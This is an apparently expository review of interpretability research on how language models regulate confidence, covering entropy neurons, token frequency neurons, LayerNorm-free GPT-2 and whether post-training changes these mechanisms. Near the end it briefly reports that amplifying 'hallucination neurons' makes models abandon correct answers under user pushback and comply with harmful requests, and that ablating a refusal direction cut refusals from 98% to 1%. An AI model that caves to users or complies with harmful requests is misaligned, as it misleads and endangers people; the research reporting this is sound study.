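A neuron in the last layer affects the prediction directly, through the logits its output weights favour, and indirectly, by changing the number that normalisation divides by. To separate these effects, Stolfo and colleagues ablated one neuron at a time, replacing its activation with its average. The total effect is the average absolute change in the model's loss:

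$$\mathrm{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}(x^{-i})\bigr|$$

where x is the final residual vector and $x^{-i}$ is the same vector after the ablation of neuron i. The direct effect, DE, is the same average with the divisor held at its value from before the ablation. The share that passes through normalisation is then 1 − DE/TE. If ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.010 on average, but only by 0.002 when the divisor stays fixed, the share is 80%.

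The test used 25,600 tokens of web text and compared six entropy neurons from GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons from the same layer. Holding the divisor fixed made a large difference for the entropy neurons but no significant difference for the random ones. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total effect. Neurons with a higher ρ also had a larger share of their effect passing through normalisation, as expected from the mechanism.

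The pattern also holds in other model families, but it is weaker in some. About 80% of the effect of the strongest entropy neurons passed through normalisation in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. Even the best candidates in those two families therefore work mostly by favouring some tokens over others. Stolfo and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture or training settings, but they did not test either explanation.

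This mechanism is easy to overlook because researchers often treat the divisor as constant when they estimate what a component does. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that, for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, this causes an average error of 49% of the size of the true effect.

Directions that don't line up with any one neuron can also affect confidence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Some of the directions learned for Gemma 2 2B lay close to the null space. Removing one of these from the residual stream had a disproportionate effect on entropy, and the effect shrank when the researchers froze the normalisation. That direction had an opposite partner, and the pair's combined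 activation correlated strongly with the model's entropy. If the model adjusts confidence through directions like these, many neurons could each contribute a little to one direction, and a search for a few outstanding neurons would miss most of them.

The null space may not be literally null, because a direction with a small singular value can still move the logits if enough of the vector lies along it. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) supports this with analyses of Pythia-1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 models. Some of these directions' importance might come from normalisation, but we can't tell how much from the label "null". The frozen-divisor test is better evidence because it measures the direct effect on the logits separately from the effect through normalisation.

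### Entropy neurons on ordinary and repeated text

Fixing a neuron's activation at chosen values shows what effects the neuron can have, but Gurnee and colleagues noted that this doesn't prove a model uses it to express uncertainty. Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked at the neurons' natural activity. They clipped the activation of neuron 11.2378 (number 2,378 in layer 11), one of the strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Small, by resetting it to its average whenever it rose above that average. They then compared the loss on each token with and without clipping.

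With the neuron working normally, the loss was slightly higher where the model was right and much lower where it was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes", as in "mesotherapy". The neuron was active at that point and kept the loss from spiking. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B showed the same trade-off. Log loss is very high for confident mistakes, which gives a clear reason why pre-training would produce neurons like these.

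The largest effects came from repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of web text followed by an exact copy. In the second copy, the model can predict each token by looking up what came next in the first, and its entropy drops. Four of the six entropy neurons changed their activity substantially. When the researchers clipped neuron 11.2378 to its average from the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to a further 70%.

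That percentage is large for one of the 3,072 neurons in its layer, but it was measured in an artificial setting where entropy was already low. On 1,000 natural passages that repeat a run of six tokens, clipping the same neuron cut entropy by up to 20%. Clipping two of the other entropy neurons on the pasted text increased entropy slightly, so those two had been lowering it.

Neuron 11.2870 fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repeat. Stolfo and colleagues give the example of a text that contains "Mr. Smith" and later "Mr." again. The next word may well be "Smith", but it could be another name, so extra uncertainty makes sense at the start of a repeat, and less of it as the match gets longer.

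The activity of neuron 11.2378 depends on an attention head in the middle of the network. Disabling that head cut the neuron's average activation on repeated text from about 9 to about 4. But when Stolfo and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average output over repeated text, the activation stayed at about 8. The neuron seems to respond mostly to a general signal that the text is repeating, and much less to which tokens are repeating. Components in later layers probably relay this signal, because the head's direct contribution often lowers the neuron's activation.

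### Token frequency neurons

Entropy neurons pull a prediction towards an even spread over the vocabulary. When nothing is known about the next token, a guess based on overall token frequencies is better than an even spread, because some tokens, such as "the", are far more common than others. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's predictions move closer to the token frequencies in its training data when the model is uncertain. They called the neurons that help control this shift "token frequency neurons".

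To find them, they built a frequency direction in the logits. Its entry for token t is the log of the token's frequency, minus the average of that log over the vocabulary:

$$v_t = \ln p_t - \overline{\ln p}$$

They then repeated the ablation test, this time holding fixed the logits' component along v rather than the normalisation's divisor. For some last-layer neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, much of the ablation's effect disappeared. In the Pythia models, ablating these neurons changed the output's distance from the frequency distribution about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did, but in GPT-2 Small, ablating the entropy neurons changed it much more.

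Token frequency neurons act on the logits directly, so they can change the order of the tokens, which a change in temperature cannot do. Suppose a rare token's logit is 1 higher than a common token's, and the common token appears 400 times as often in the training data. Adding 0.2 times each token's log frequency to its logit shifts the difference by 0.2 × ln 400, or about 1.2, in favour of the common token, which then leads by about 0.2. Token frequency neurons are therefore a less natural explanation for a rise in confidence that leaves the answer unchanged, but they might help explain cases where post-training also changes the answer.

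When neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M becomes more active, the model's prediction moves closer to the token frequency distribution, even though the neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings the prediction closer to the true frequencies. The neuron's effect on confidence also depends on the text. In ordinary text it usually raised entropy, making the model less confident. On repeated text, clipping the neuron raised entropy, so its extra activity had been making the model more confident.

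### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through normalisation, they should stop working in a model that has none. Baroni and colleagues built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Replacing them all at once breaks the model, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned in between. On a filtered set of varied text, the final models had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best version with LayerNorm. As a control, they also fine-tuned ordinary GPT-2 models for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place.

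In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three entropy neurons together lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, the same ablation changed neither entropy nor loss.

The model without LayerNorm gives the cleanest support for the mechanism, because its neurons survived but had no effect. The same three neurons had the highest ratio of weight norm to LogitVar in the original model, the fine-tuned control and the model without LayerNorm, and they still wrote mostly into the null space in all three. Weight measurements alone could not have revealed that they had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. Ablating them also mattered noticeably less in the control than in the original, after only 500 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary web text. Baroni and colleagues point to a slightly smaller null space as a possible reason. So a neuron can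 lose some of its influence in further training while keeping the features that identify it.

The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and its ECE rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper's text gives the first ECE as 0.0019, but the confidence interval beside it runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) The disabled neurons don't explain all of this change, because entropy fell by about 12%, several times what the top three neurons account for.

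Baroni and colleagues tested the idea in GPT-2 Small by ablating the top three entropy neurons in the fine-tuned control. Its entropy then matched that of the model without LayerNorm, at about 2.785 nats, but its loss still differed by about 2%. The two models' uncertainty was distributed differently across predictions, and Baroni and colleagues concluded that more complex mechanisms must contribute to the overconfidence.

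In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four models, ablating the top three entropy neurons together moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. This happened even though the neurons met the weight criteria.

### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons affect what a model answers as well as how sure it is. Since these neurons become active on repeated text, they might reduce copying from the prompt. The researchers wrote prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", which a model can complete by copying "Italy" or by recalling "France". They classified each completion as copied, recalled or neither, then replaced the entropy neurons' activations with their averages and counted how many completions changed category. For comparison, they did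 the same with 100 random sets of other neurons.

Ablating the 12 entropy neurons chosen from the 8,192 neurons in Phi-1.5's last layer changed the category of 1.0% of completions, which ranked in the top 1% against random sets of neurons. The share was 0.5% for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 0.3% for GPT-2 and 0.1% for Pythia 1.4B. In Mistral and Pythia, the effect exceeded that of only about 91 to 93% of the random sets.

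The breakdown supports only part of Tighidet and colleagues' conclusion that entropy neurons suppress copying in favour of stored knowledge. Each cell shows the percentage of completions that switched to copying after entropy neurons were ablated, with the average for random neurons in brackets.

| Model | From neither to copied | From recalled to copied |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) |
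| Llama 3 8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) |
| GPT-2 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) |

In four of the five models, the ablation turned some completions that were neither copied nor recalled into copies. It turned recalled answers into copies more often than random ablations did in Phi-1.5 and Mistral, but less often in the other three models. GPT-2 lost more of its recalled answers under this ablation (6.2%) than under random ablations (3.8%), but this ablation turned none of them into copies.

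The mechanism should produce small effects here, because Tighidet and colleagues had each model always output its most probable token, which a purely temperature-like change cannot alter. Every switch in the table must therefore come from whatever these neurons do besides rescaling the logits. Tighidet and colleagues also defined the null space more broadly than Stolfo and colleagues had, with 40 directions in GPT-2 compared with 12, which may have let in neurons with more direct influence on the logits.

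The results also depend heavily on the replacement value. For Llama 3 8B, replacing each neuron's activation with its average changed 0.5% of completions, and using the median changed 0.1%. Setting each neuron three standard deviations above its average, or to its highest observed value if that was lower, changed 99.5%. Each neuron stayed within its observed range, but holding all of them that high on every prompt is far from normal operation, so the 99.5% figure is weak evidence of their usual role. Anyone using ablation to explain a change in confidence must also choose a replacement value, and the result is more convincing if it holds for several.

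In Llama 3 8B, the neurons with low LogitVar and high ρ had smaller weight norms than other neurons in the layer, so Tighidet and colleagues dropped the norm as a criterion for entropy neurons. A neuron with small weights can still add a long vector if its activation is high. A search for large norms, like the one Gurnee and colleagues ran in GPT-2, could therefore miss the entropy neurons of newer models.

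### The missing comparison with post-trained models

There is good causal evidence that entropy neurons regulate confidence in at least a few models. However, none of these experiments measured how much of the difference in confidence between a base model and its post-trained version passes through these neurons. The fine-tuned control of Baroni and colleagues comes closest, but its fine-tuning was only further training on web text, without instructions, preferences or rewards.

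These effects seem too small to support a purely local explanation. The 3% that three neurons account for in GPT-2 Medium is about 0.09 nats per token. Yang, Li and Holtzman found that post-training typically divides the branching factor by two to five, which corresponds to a fall of 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. The comparison is rough, because they studied much larger Llama models generating their own text. It also understates what entropy neurons could do, because replacing an activation with its average removes only its variation from token to token, not its average contribution. If post-training lowered an entropy neuron's average activation, every prediction would get sharper, but this kind of ablation would not reveal the shift in either model.

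Evidence that entropy neurons affect confidence would not show that post-training had changed them, because confidence takes shape over several layers before it reaches them. Stolfo and colleagues measured confidence by entropy and loss on running text. They left question answering to future work, though it provides most of the evidence on post-training and calibration. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base and post-trained models and finds that their entropy neurons largely overlap. However, it identifies the neurons by weight norm and LogitVar, which in GPT-2 stayed much the same even after the neurons had stopped working.

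## Whether base and post-trained models share the same confidence neurons

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues checked whether post-training gives a model different entropy neurons or changes the weights of the ones it already has. They found nearly the same neurons in base and post-trained models, with nearly the same weights, and concluded that these neurons don't explain the change in confidence. This is the most direct comparison available, so it matters how much overlap between two sets of neurons can prove.

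### Ten neurons from each model

Du and colleagues compared the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 with the developers' final instruction-tuned versions. For Llama 3.1 and Mistral, they also compared the base model with a version that had received only SFT.

In every model, they took the MLP neurons of the last layer, kept the 25% with the largest weight norms, and from these selected the 10 with the lowest LogitVar. These are the usual signs of an entropy neuron. Du and colleagues then counted how many neurons were in both models' sets of ten. For the shared neurons, they also compared the ratio

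$$r = \left|\frac{\|w_{out}\|}{\log \mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{out})}\right|$$

which averaged 0.0880 over all the entropy neurons. The last column gives the average difference in r between the two models as a percentage of 0.0880.

| Base model | Compared with | Shared neurons (of 10) | Difference in r | Share of 0.0880 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 10 | 0.000112 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | 8 | 0.000815 | 0.9% |
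| Mistral 7B | SFT | 8 | 0.000089 | 0.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Instruct | 9 | 0.000030 | 0.03% |
| Llama 2 7B | Instruct | 9 | 0.001712 | 1.9% |

Du and colleagues describe the differences as generally less than 1% of the average, which is true of every pair except Llama 2. Their plots of weight norm against LogitVar for the whole last layer also look very similar before and after post-training. In the body of the paper, they write that the overlap "suggests" that entropy neurons cannot explain the differences in confidence, and that explaining them will require more sophisticated tools. In the abstract, they state without hedging that the differences "cannot be attributed to entropy neurons".

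The comparison of r is weaker evidence than its small percentages suggest. The logarithm shrinks changes in LogitVar. For example, if a neuron's LogitVar is 0.0003, raising it by 10% changes r by only 1.2%. The average also leaves out any neuron that changed enough to drop out of the top ten. Finally, a difference of 1 or 2% is hard to interpret unless we know how much r varies among entropy neurons. If their values ran only from 0.087 to 0.089, Llama 2's difference of 0.0017 would be large.

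### Counts, ranks and chance

A raw count depends on the size of the sets, since 8 shared neurons mean much less for sets of 1,000 than for sets of 10. The Jaccard index adjusts for size by dividing the number of shared neurons by the number that appear in at least one of the sets:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two sets of ten neurons share 8, they contain 12 different neurons in total, so their Jaccard index (J) is 8/12, or 0.67. If they share 9, J is 9/11, or 0.82, and if they are identical, J is 1. Sharing 8 of ten neurons looks weaker as a Jaccard index of 0.67 than as an overlap of 80%, so it helps to know which measure a paper uses.

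Neither number measures how far the other neurons moved. The count would drop by one whether the base model's tenth neuron fell to 11th place or to 3,000th. Two of Llama 3.1's top ten neurons dropped out in the instruct version, and a few near-ties around tenth place could explain that.

Rank correlation takes account of such movements by comparing the order of two whole lists. Kendall's version checks whether both lists put each pair of items in the same order. It is 1 for identical lists and −1 for reversed ones. The norm filter shortlists 3,584 of the 14,336 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B's last layer, but only about 0.6% of the pairs on that shortlist include one of the top ten. The correlation would therefore mostly reflect the order of neurons that have nothing to do with entropy.

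Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) met this problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* when they ranked the connections inside GPT-2 Small by importance. They compared two fast ranking methods with a slower reference method. The fast method with the lower Kendall correlation to the reference was often better at finding the connections the model needed, so they also measured the overlap of the top n connections for every n from 1 to 400. Plotting the same measure for entropy neurons would show whether the overlap at n = 10 is typical.

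Researchers usually judge an overlap against chance, using the hypergeometric distribution. Suppose one set contains K of the N neurons in a layer, and someone draws n neurons at random. The probability that exactly k of them are in the set is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

and the average number is nK/N. Two random sets of 10 from Llama 3.1's last layer would share 10 × 10/14,336, or 0.007 neurons on average. A fairer calculation draws both sets from the shortlist of 3,584, assuming that the two models have the same shortlist, and gives 0.028. The probability of sharing at least 8 is then about 3 in 10²¹.

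Chance is an implausible explanation for the overlap to begin with, though, so ruling it out shows little. Random sets from the shortlist have a neuron in common only 2.8% of the time, so the overlap would be significant at the usual 5% level even if post-training had replaced nine of the ten entropy neurons.

### Why weight-based sets overlap

A post-trained model starts as a copy of its base model, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. Because the selection rule uses only the weights, almost any set of neurons it could pick would overlap between the two models, whether or not those neurons are related to confidence.

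Comparisons of whole models fit this account. *DOCS* (2025) introduces a similarity index for weight matrices and applies it to base and instruction-tuned models from the Yi 1.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. The index was above 0.7 for every matrix. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tried to work out how models are related from their weights alone. Four similarity measures all gave high scores to models with the same base. A more sensitive measure, which compares the directions in each matrix, could still detect differences between post-training methods, so the changes, though small, are not just noise.

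Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, built a test of whether two models share an ancestor. On small GPT-2-style models, it perfectly separated a model's descendants from independently trained models, even though some descendants had lost up to 70% of their weights. The paper also uses the fact that neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes. Two independently trained models could therefore have equally effective entropy neurons at entirely different indices. Matching indices are mainly evidence of common ancestry, and showing that the neurons also share a function requires further evidence.

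The overlap rules out one strong version of the localised explanation, in which post-training replaces most of the ten selected neurons with others or changes their output weights so much that they no longer meet the criteria. High similarity between whole matrices would not rule this out, because a few neurons could change a great deal while the other 14,000 stayed almost the same.

### Better controls

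One useful control would be a set of neurons also chosen by their weights but with no known connection to confidence. Researchers could take the ten neurons on the same shortlist with the highest LogitVar, which push strongly for or against particular tokens, and count how many the two models share. If they shared 8 to 10, the overlap of the entropy neurons would not be unusual, but if they shared only 4, it would suggest that post-training had left entropy neurons unusually intact.

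Another option is to add random noise to the base model's weights, scaled so that each neuron moves as far as it did in post-training, and then select ten neurons again. Their overlap with the original ten shows how much overlap to expect if the weights had moved at random. A lower overlap in the real post-trained model would suggest that post-training changed these neurons systematically.

The cut-offs also need checking. A rule that selects ten neurons will find ten in any model, however many real entropy neurons it has. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 25% norm filter may have removed the best candidates, because the most likely entropy neurons that Tighidet and colleagues found in the closely related Llama 3 8B had small norms. Repeating the selection with sets of 5, 20 and 50 neurons, with and without the norm filter, would show how much the result depends on these cut-offs.

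Selecting neurons by their effect would be better still. Stolfo and colleagues ablated each final-layer neuron over 4,000 tokens and recorded how much the entropy changed and how often the model's top prediction changed. An entropy neuron should have a large effect on entropy and a small effect on the top prediction. Running the same test on a base model and its post-trained version would produce two lists with an effect size for every neuron. Shared ancestry makes these lists less certain to overlap than lists based on output weights, because a neuron's effect also depends on its activations and the rest of the residual stream. In the GPT-2 Medium control that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned on web text, the top three entropy neurons kept their places in the weight ranking but lost some of their effect.

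### What the comparison left unmeasured

Du and colleagues' evidence on entropy neurons comes entirely from weights. They did not run text through the models to record the neurons' activations, and a neuron whose weights hardly change can still add a different amount to the residual stream. They also did not ablate the neurons or patch their activations from one model into the other.

They ran such tests for other properties, and the results are a good reason for caution. To find where Llama 3.1 8B stores facts, they patched activations from a true statement into a false one and recorded which positions and layers moved the answer towards "TRUE". The maps for the base and instruct models were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. They then patched activations between the models. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained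 model, but the reverse often failed. The post-trained model had developed new representations of the facts in the same places.

The interventions showed a larger change for refusal. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing a direction that Du and colleagues found in its own activations cut this to 1%, but removing the corresponding direction found in the base model's activations cut it only to 95%. An equivalent experiment on confidence would have tested their conclusion directly.

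They also did not measure how much confidence had changed in their five pairs, and cited earlier work for the claim that it does change. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) indicates how large the effect can be. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, instruction tuning raised a Llama model's stated confidence from 49.2% to 90.4%, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. On CommonsenseQA, stated confidence rose from 46.8% to 91.1%. The entropy over the answer choices also fell, and confidence increased in every model and benchmark in the study.

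With a measured change for each pair, researchers could check whether the models whose neurons changed most also gained the most confidence. Five pairs are too few for a firm answer but enough to notice an obvious mismatch. The SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B is a possible mismatch because it shares all ten neurons with its base model, though its calibration is probably worse, judging from Luo and colleagues' measurements. This supports Du and colleagues' conclusion only weakly, because Luo and colleagues' base model was the closely related Llama 3 8B and the neurons' activations are unknown.

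### The dispute over hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons, selected by activation, are enough to predict when it will hallucinate, meaning produce a false answer that sounds plausible. They also reported that these neurons arise in pre-training. They were not studying calibration, but their claim has the same form as a claim about entropy neurons, that a small set regulates some behaviour and post-training leaves it mostly intact.

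They began with instruction-tuned models and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron j, they calculated its share of what the MLP layer adds to the residual stream at token t:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\|h_t^{(j)}\|}{\|h_t\|}$$

Here $h_t$ is the layer's whole output and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part from neuron j. They averaged this share over the words that contained the answer and, separately, over the rest of the response. They then trained a logistic regression to recognise the answer words of false responses. An L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight, drove most weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". In Llama 3.1 8B, they make up 0.02 per thousand neurons, or about nine out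 of 459,000.

Across six models, these classifiers identified false TriviaQA answers with an accuracy of 70 to 84%, compared with 56 to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions and usually on questions about things that don't exist, but on the latter the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was only 43.1% accurate, compared with 50.6% for random neurons.

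To test for a causal role, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text in the prompt, give up a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The neurons therefore seem to affect how readily a model goes along with its user, a much broader tendency than making factual errors.

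Two findings support the claim about pre-training. First, classifiers that Gao and colleagues trained on the instruction-tuned models still performed better than chance on the base models. Second, the H-Neurons' weights changed less during post-training than those of other neurons in most models. On a scale where 1 marks the neuron that changed least, their average rank was 0.97 in Mistral Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. This ranking is a much better control than random sets because it compares the H-Neurons with others that went through the same training. Researchers could easily rank entropy neurons in the same way.

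However, Gao and colleagues never ran a new search for neurons in a base model. Their evidence shows that the classifier's nine neurons already contained the information before post-training, but a search of the base model might pick nine others.

### Repeated searches for the same neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, measured the overlap of such sets directly. They repeated the search, with somewhat different labelling, in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. Both are instruction-tuned, so the study compares datasets and related models, not a base model with its post-trained version. The questions came from TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and NQ-Open, a set of general questions from the web.

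The search again found neurons that predict false answers. In Gemma, the classifiers' AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, with only 4 to 9 neurons each. The sets themselves had less in common. (The overlaps within Gemma use a second TriviaQA run, which selected 10 neurons.)

| Sets compared | Shared neurons | Jaccard index | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
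| Gemma: TriviaQA and BioASQ | 4 | 0.286 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gemma: TriviaQA and NQ-Open | 1 | 0.077 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gemma: BioASQ and NQ-Open | 0 | 0 | – |
| Gemma on TriviaQA and MedGemma on BioASQ | 3 | 0.231 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ |

No neuron appears in all three of Gemma's sets. The sets for TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one neuron out of 13. This overlap is significant under a hypergeometric test because, with 348,160 neurons in the model, nearly any overlap exceeds what chance would produce.

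The Jaccard index of 0.286 is best judged against the overlap between repeated searches in the same model, which is also well below 1. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on random resamples of the same dataset, the average index was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set. An L1 penalty tends to keep one neuron from such a correlated group and discard the rest, and small changes in the data can alter which one it keeps. With a penalty that spreads weight over the whole group, at most a quarter of the original neurons stayed near the top of the ranking.

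The classifier from NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the sets from these two datasets had no neurons in common. Different sets can therefore carry much the same information. If a similar search found different confidence neurons in a base model and its post-trained version, the difference might come from the search rather than from post-training.

The causal results are less convincing than Cavus and colleagues suggest. Switching off nine neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Their significance test compares the intervention with no intervention, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the effect goes beyond the random baseline. The drop in accuracy is also odd, because switching off neurons that cause hallucination should make a model more accurate.

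Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, had already questioned the claim on other grounds. They ran the search in five instruction-tuned models and six domains, including law, finance, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 when they applied a classifier to a domain it wasn't trained on. This transfer is much weaker than Cavus and colleagues found, probably because their three datasets all contain short factual questions, while Vaddi and Vaddi's include tasks as different as sorting financial news by tone and spotting security flaws in code.

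Vaddi and Vaddi also found no significant causal effect. Switching the neurons off changed the rate of false answers by about 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activations had no larger effect. They interpret the neurons as markers of hallucination that don't control it. The experiment does not show whether the neurons affect compliance, which Gao and colleagues measured.

Their repeatability was similar to that in Gemma, with an average Jaccard index of 0.467 across searches with different random seeds. Prompting Nemotron-Mini 4B to think step by step about general-knowledge questions reduced the number of selected neurons from 131 to 55, even though the model was unchanged. This is another reason to give both models identical text when comparing their activations.

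These results suggest judging an overlap against two realistic limits. The upper limit is the overlap between repeated searches of the same model, and the lower limit is the overlap between sets of neurons unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose repeated searches for confidence neurons have a Jaccard index of 0.47, unrelated sets have 0.05, and the base and post-trained models have 0.40. The overlap between the models is then (0.40 − 0.05)/(0.47 − 0.05), or 83% of the way from the lower limit to the upper one, which is close to no detectable change. For Du and colleagues' rule, the upper limit is exactly 1 because selecting neurons by their weights gives the same set every time. The lower limit is missing, and it could be nearly as high as the overlap they found.

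### Overlap and function

Even a well-calibrated measure of overlap shows only which components two sets share. Hanna and colleagues tested how well overlap predicts what the components do. They studied circuits in GPT-2 Small. A circuit is a small part of the network that should be able to carry out one task by itself. In one task, the model reads that a war began in 1741 and has to give a later year for its end.

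To test a circuit, they ran the model normally inside it and replaced the signals on every other connection with those from an altered prompt, such as one where the war began in 1701. A circuit is faithful if the model still does the original task. They scored this as

$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where m is the performance with only the circuit intact, b is the full model's performance on the original prompts, and b′ is its performance on the altered ones. A score of 1 means that the circuit accounts for the whole behaviour, and 0 means that it accounts for none of it.

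High overlap did not guarantee a high score. Earlier researchers had manually identified the attention heads GPT-2 Small uses to determine who receives something in a sentence. An automatic method found a circuit with at least 90% of these components, but it scored 0. A circuit that met the same standard on the war task scored 51%. In a test of grammatical agreement, the automatic circuits failed until they included the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which a measure of overlap weights no more than any other connection.

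Overlap is also symmetrical, so it can't show whether one circuit performs another's task better than the reverse. The circuit for naming a country from its capital and the circuit for naming the category of a thing had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

Overlap was still informative at the extremes. Across all pairs of tasks, it correlated with faithfulness at 0.86, and it predicted faithfulness poorly mainly in the middle of its range. Du and colleagues' Jaccard indices, from 0.67 to 1, are towards the top of that range. However, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits inside a single model, where a shared component has the same weights in both circuits. A neuron in a base model and its counterpart after post-training can differ in their weights and in the input they receive, so even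 a perfect overlap would not show that the two neurons do the same thing.

The same kind of score would work for confidence. Researchers would run both models on identical text, copy what the ten neurons add to the residual stream from the post-trained model into the base model, and calculate

$$S = \frac{H_{base} - H_{patched}}{H_{base} - H_{post}}$$

where each H is an average next-token entropy. If the base model's entropy is 1.6 nats, the post-trained model's is 0.8, and copying the neurons' output lowers the base model's to 1.5, then S is 12.5%. Doing the same with 100 random sets of ten neurons from the last layer would show whether 12.5% is unusual. A value of S close to zero would be far better support for Du and colleagues' conclusion than the overlap is, and a value close to one would refute it even if the two models shared all ten neurons.

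## What localised and distributed explanations predict

Copying the output of ten entropy neurons from one model into another would test only one localised explanation. Post-training could also raise confidence through other neurons, the final normalisation or the unembedding matrix. All of these affect the gap between the logits of competing tokens, so it helps to write out that gap in full.

### The margin between two tokens

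Take a model with RMSNorm, and let x be the final residual vector, s the normalisation's divisor (the root mean square of the entries of x), γ its learned scale, or gain, and u a token's row of the unembedding matrix. The margin between tokens a and b is then

$$m = z_a - z_b = \frac{\delta\cdot x}{s}, \qquad \delta = \gamma\odot(u_a-u_b)$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If a and b share nearly all the probability, a gets $1/(1+e^{-m})$ of it. The vector x is the sum of the contributions $c_i$ of the embedding, the attention heads and the neurons, so the margin is a sum too, with a shared divisor:

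$$m = \frac{1}{s}\sum_i \delta\cdot c_i$$

Post-training can raise the margin in three ways:

- It can make the divisor s smaller. Shrinking the whole of x achieves nothing, because δ·x shrinks with it. The length has to come out of parts of x that don't affect the logits, such as the null space. Every margin at that position then grows by the same factor.
- It can change the gain or the unembedding weights. Multiplying every gain by 1.5 is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.67 for every token of every text. An uneven change favours some tokens over others.
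- It can add content to x along δ. This raises the margin between a and b, but affects another pair of tokens only as far as that pair's direction overlaps with δ.

A comparison of entropy neurons can miss the second route. LogitVar divides by the length of each unembedding row, so multiplying the whole matrix by 1.5 would not change any neuron's LogitVar or weight norm. The same ten neurons would rank highest, even though every logit would be 1.5 times as large. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two models' gains and unembedding matrices.

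The first route can also occur without any change to the entropy neurons' output weights, because earlier layers can change how active the neurons are. Suppose the part of x that affects the logits has length 10, and an entropy neuron adds a length of 17 in the null space, for a total of 19.7. If post-training changes the earlier layers so that the neuron is half as active, it adds only 8.5 and the total falls to 13.1. Every margin then grows by a factor of 1.5. A change to the neuron's input weights could have the same effect, and the usual criteria for entropy neurons don't use those weights either.

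### One rise in confidence, several causes

Suppose the base model's margin for the right answer is 2, which gives it a probability of 0.88. After post-training, the margin is 3 and the probability is 0.95. A smaller divisor could have multiplied the margin by 1.5, one neuron could have added 1, or 1,000 neurons could have added 0.001 each.

The output is the same in each case, but different interventions undo it. A temperature of 1.5 reverses the scaling, and restoring the one neuron to its base value reverses the second change. In the third case, restoring ten of the neurons lowers the margin by only 0.01, which moves the probability from 0.953 to 0.952.

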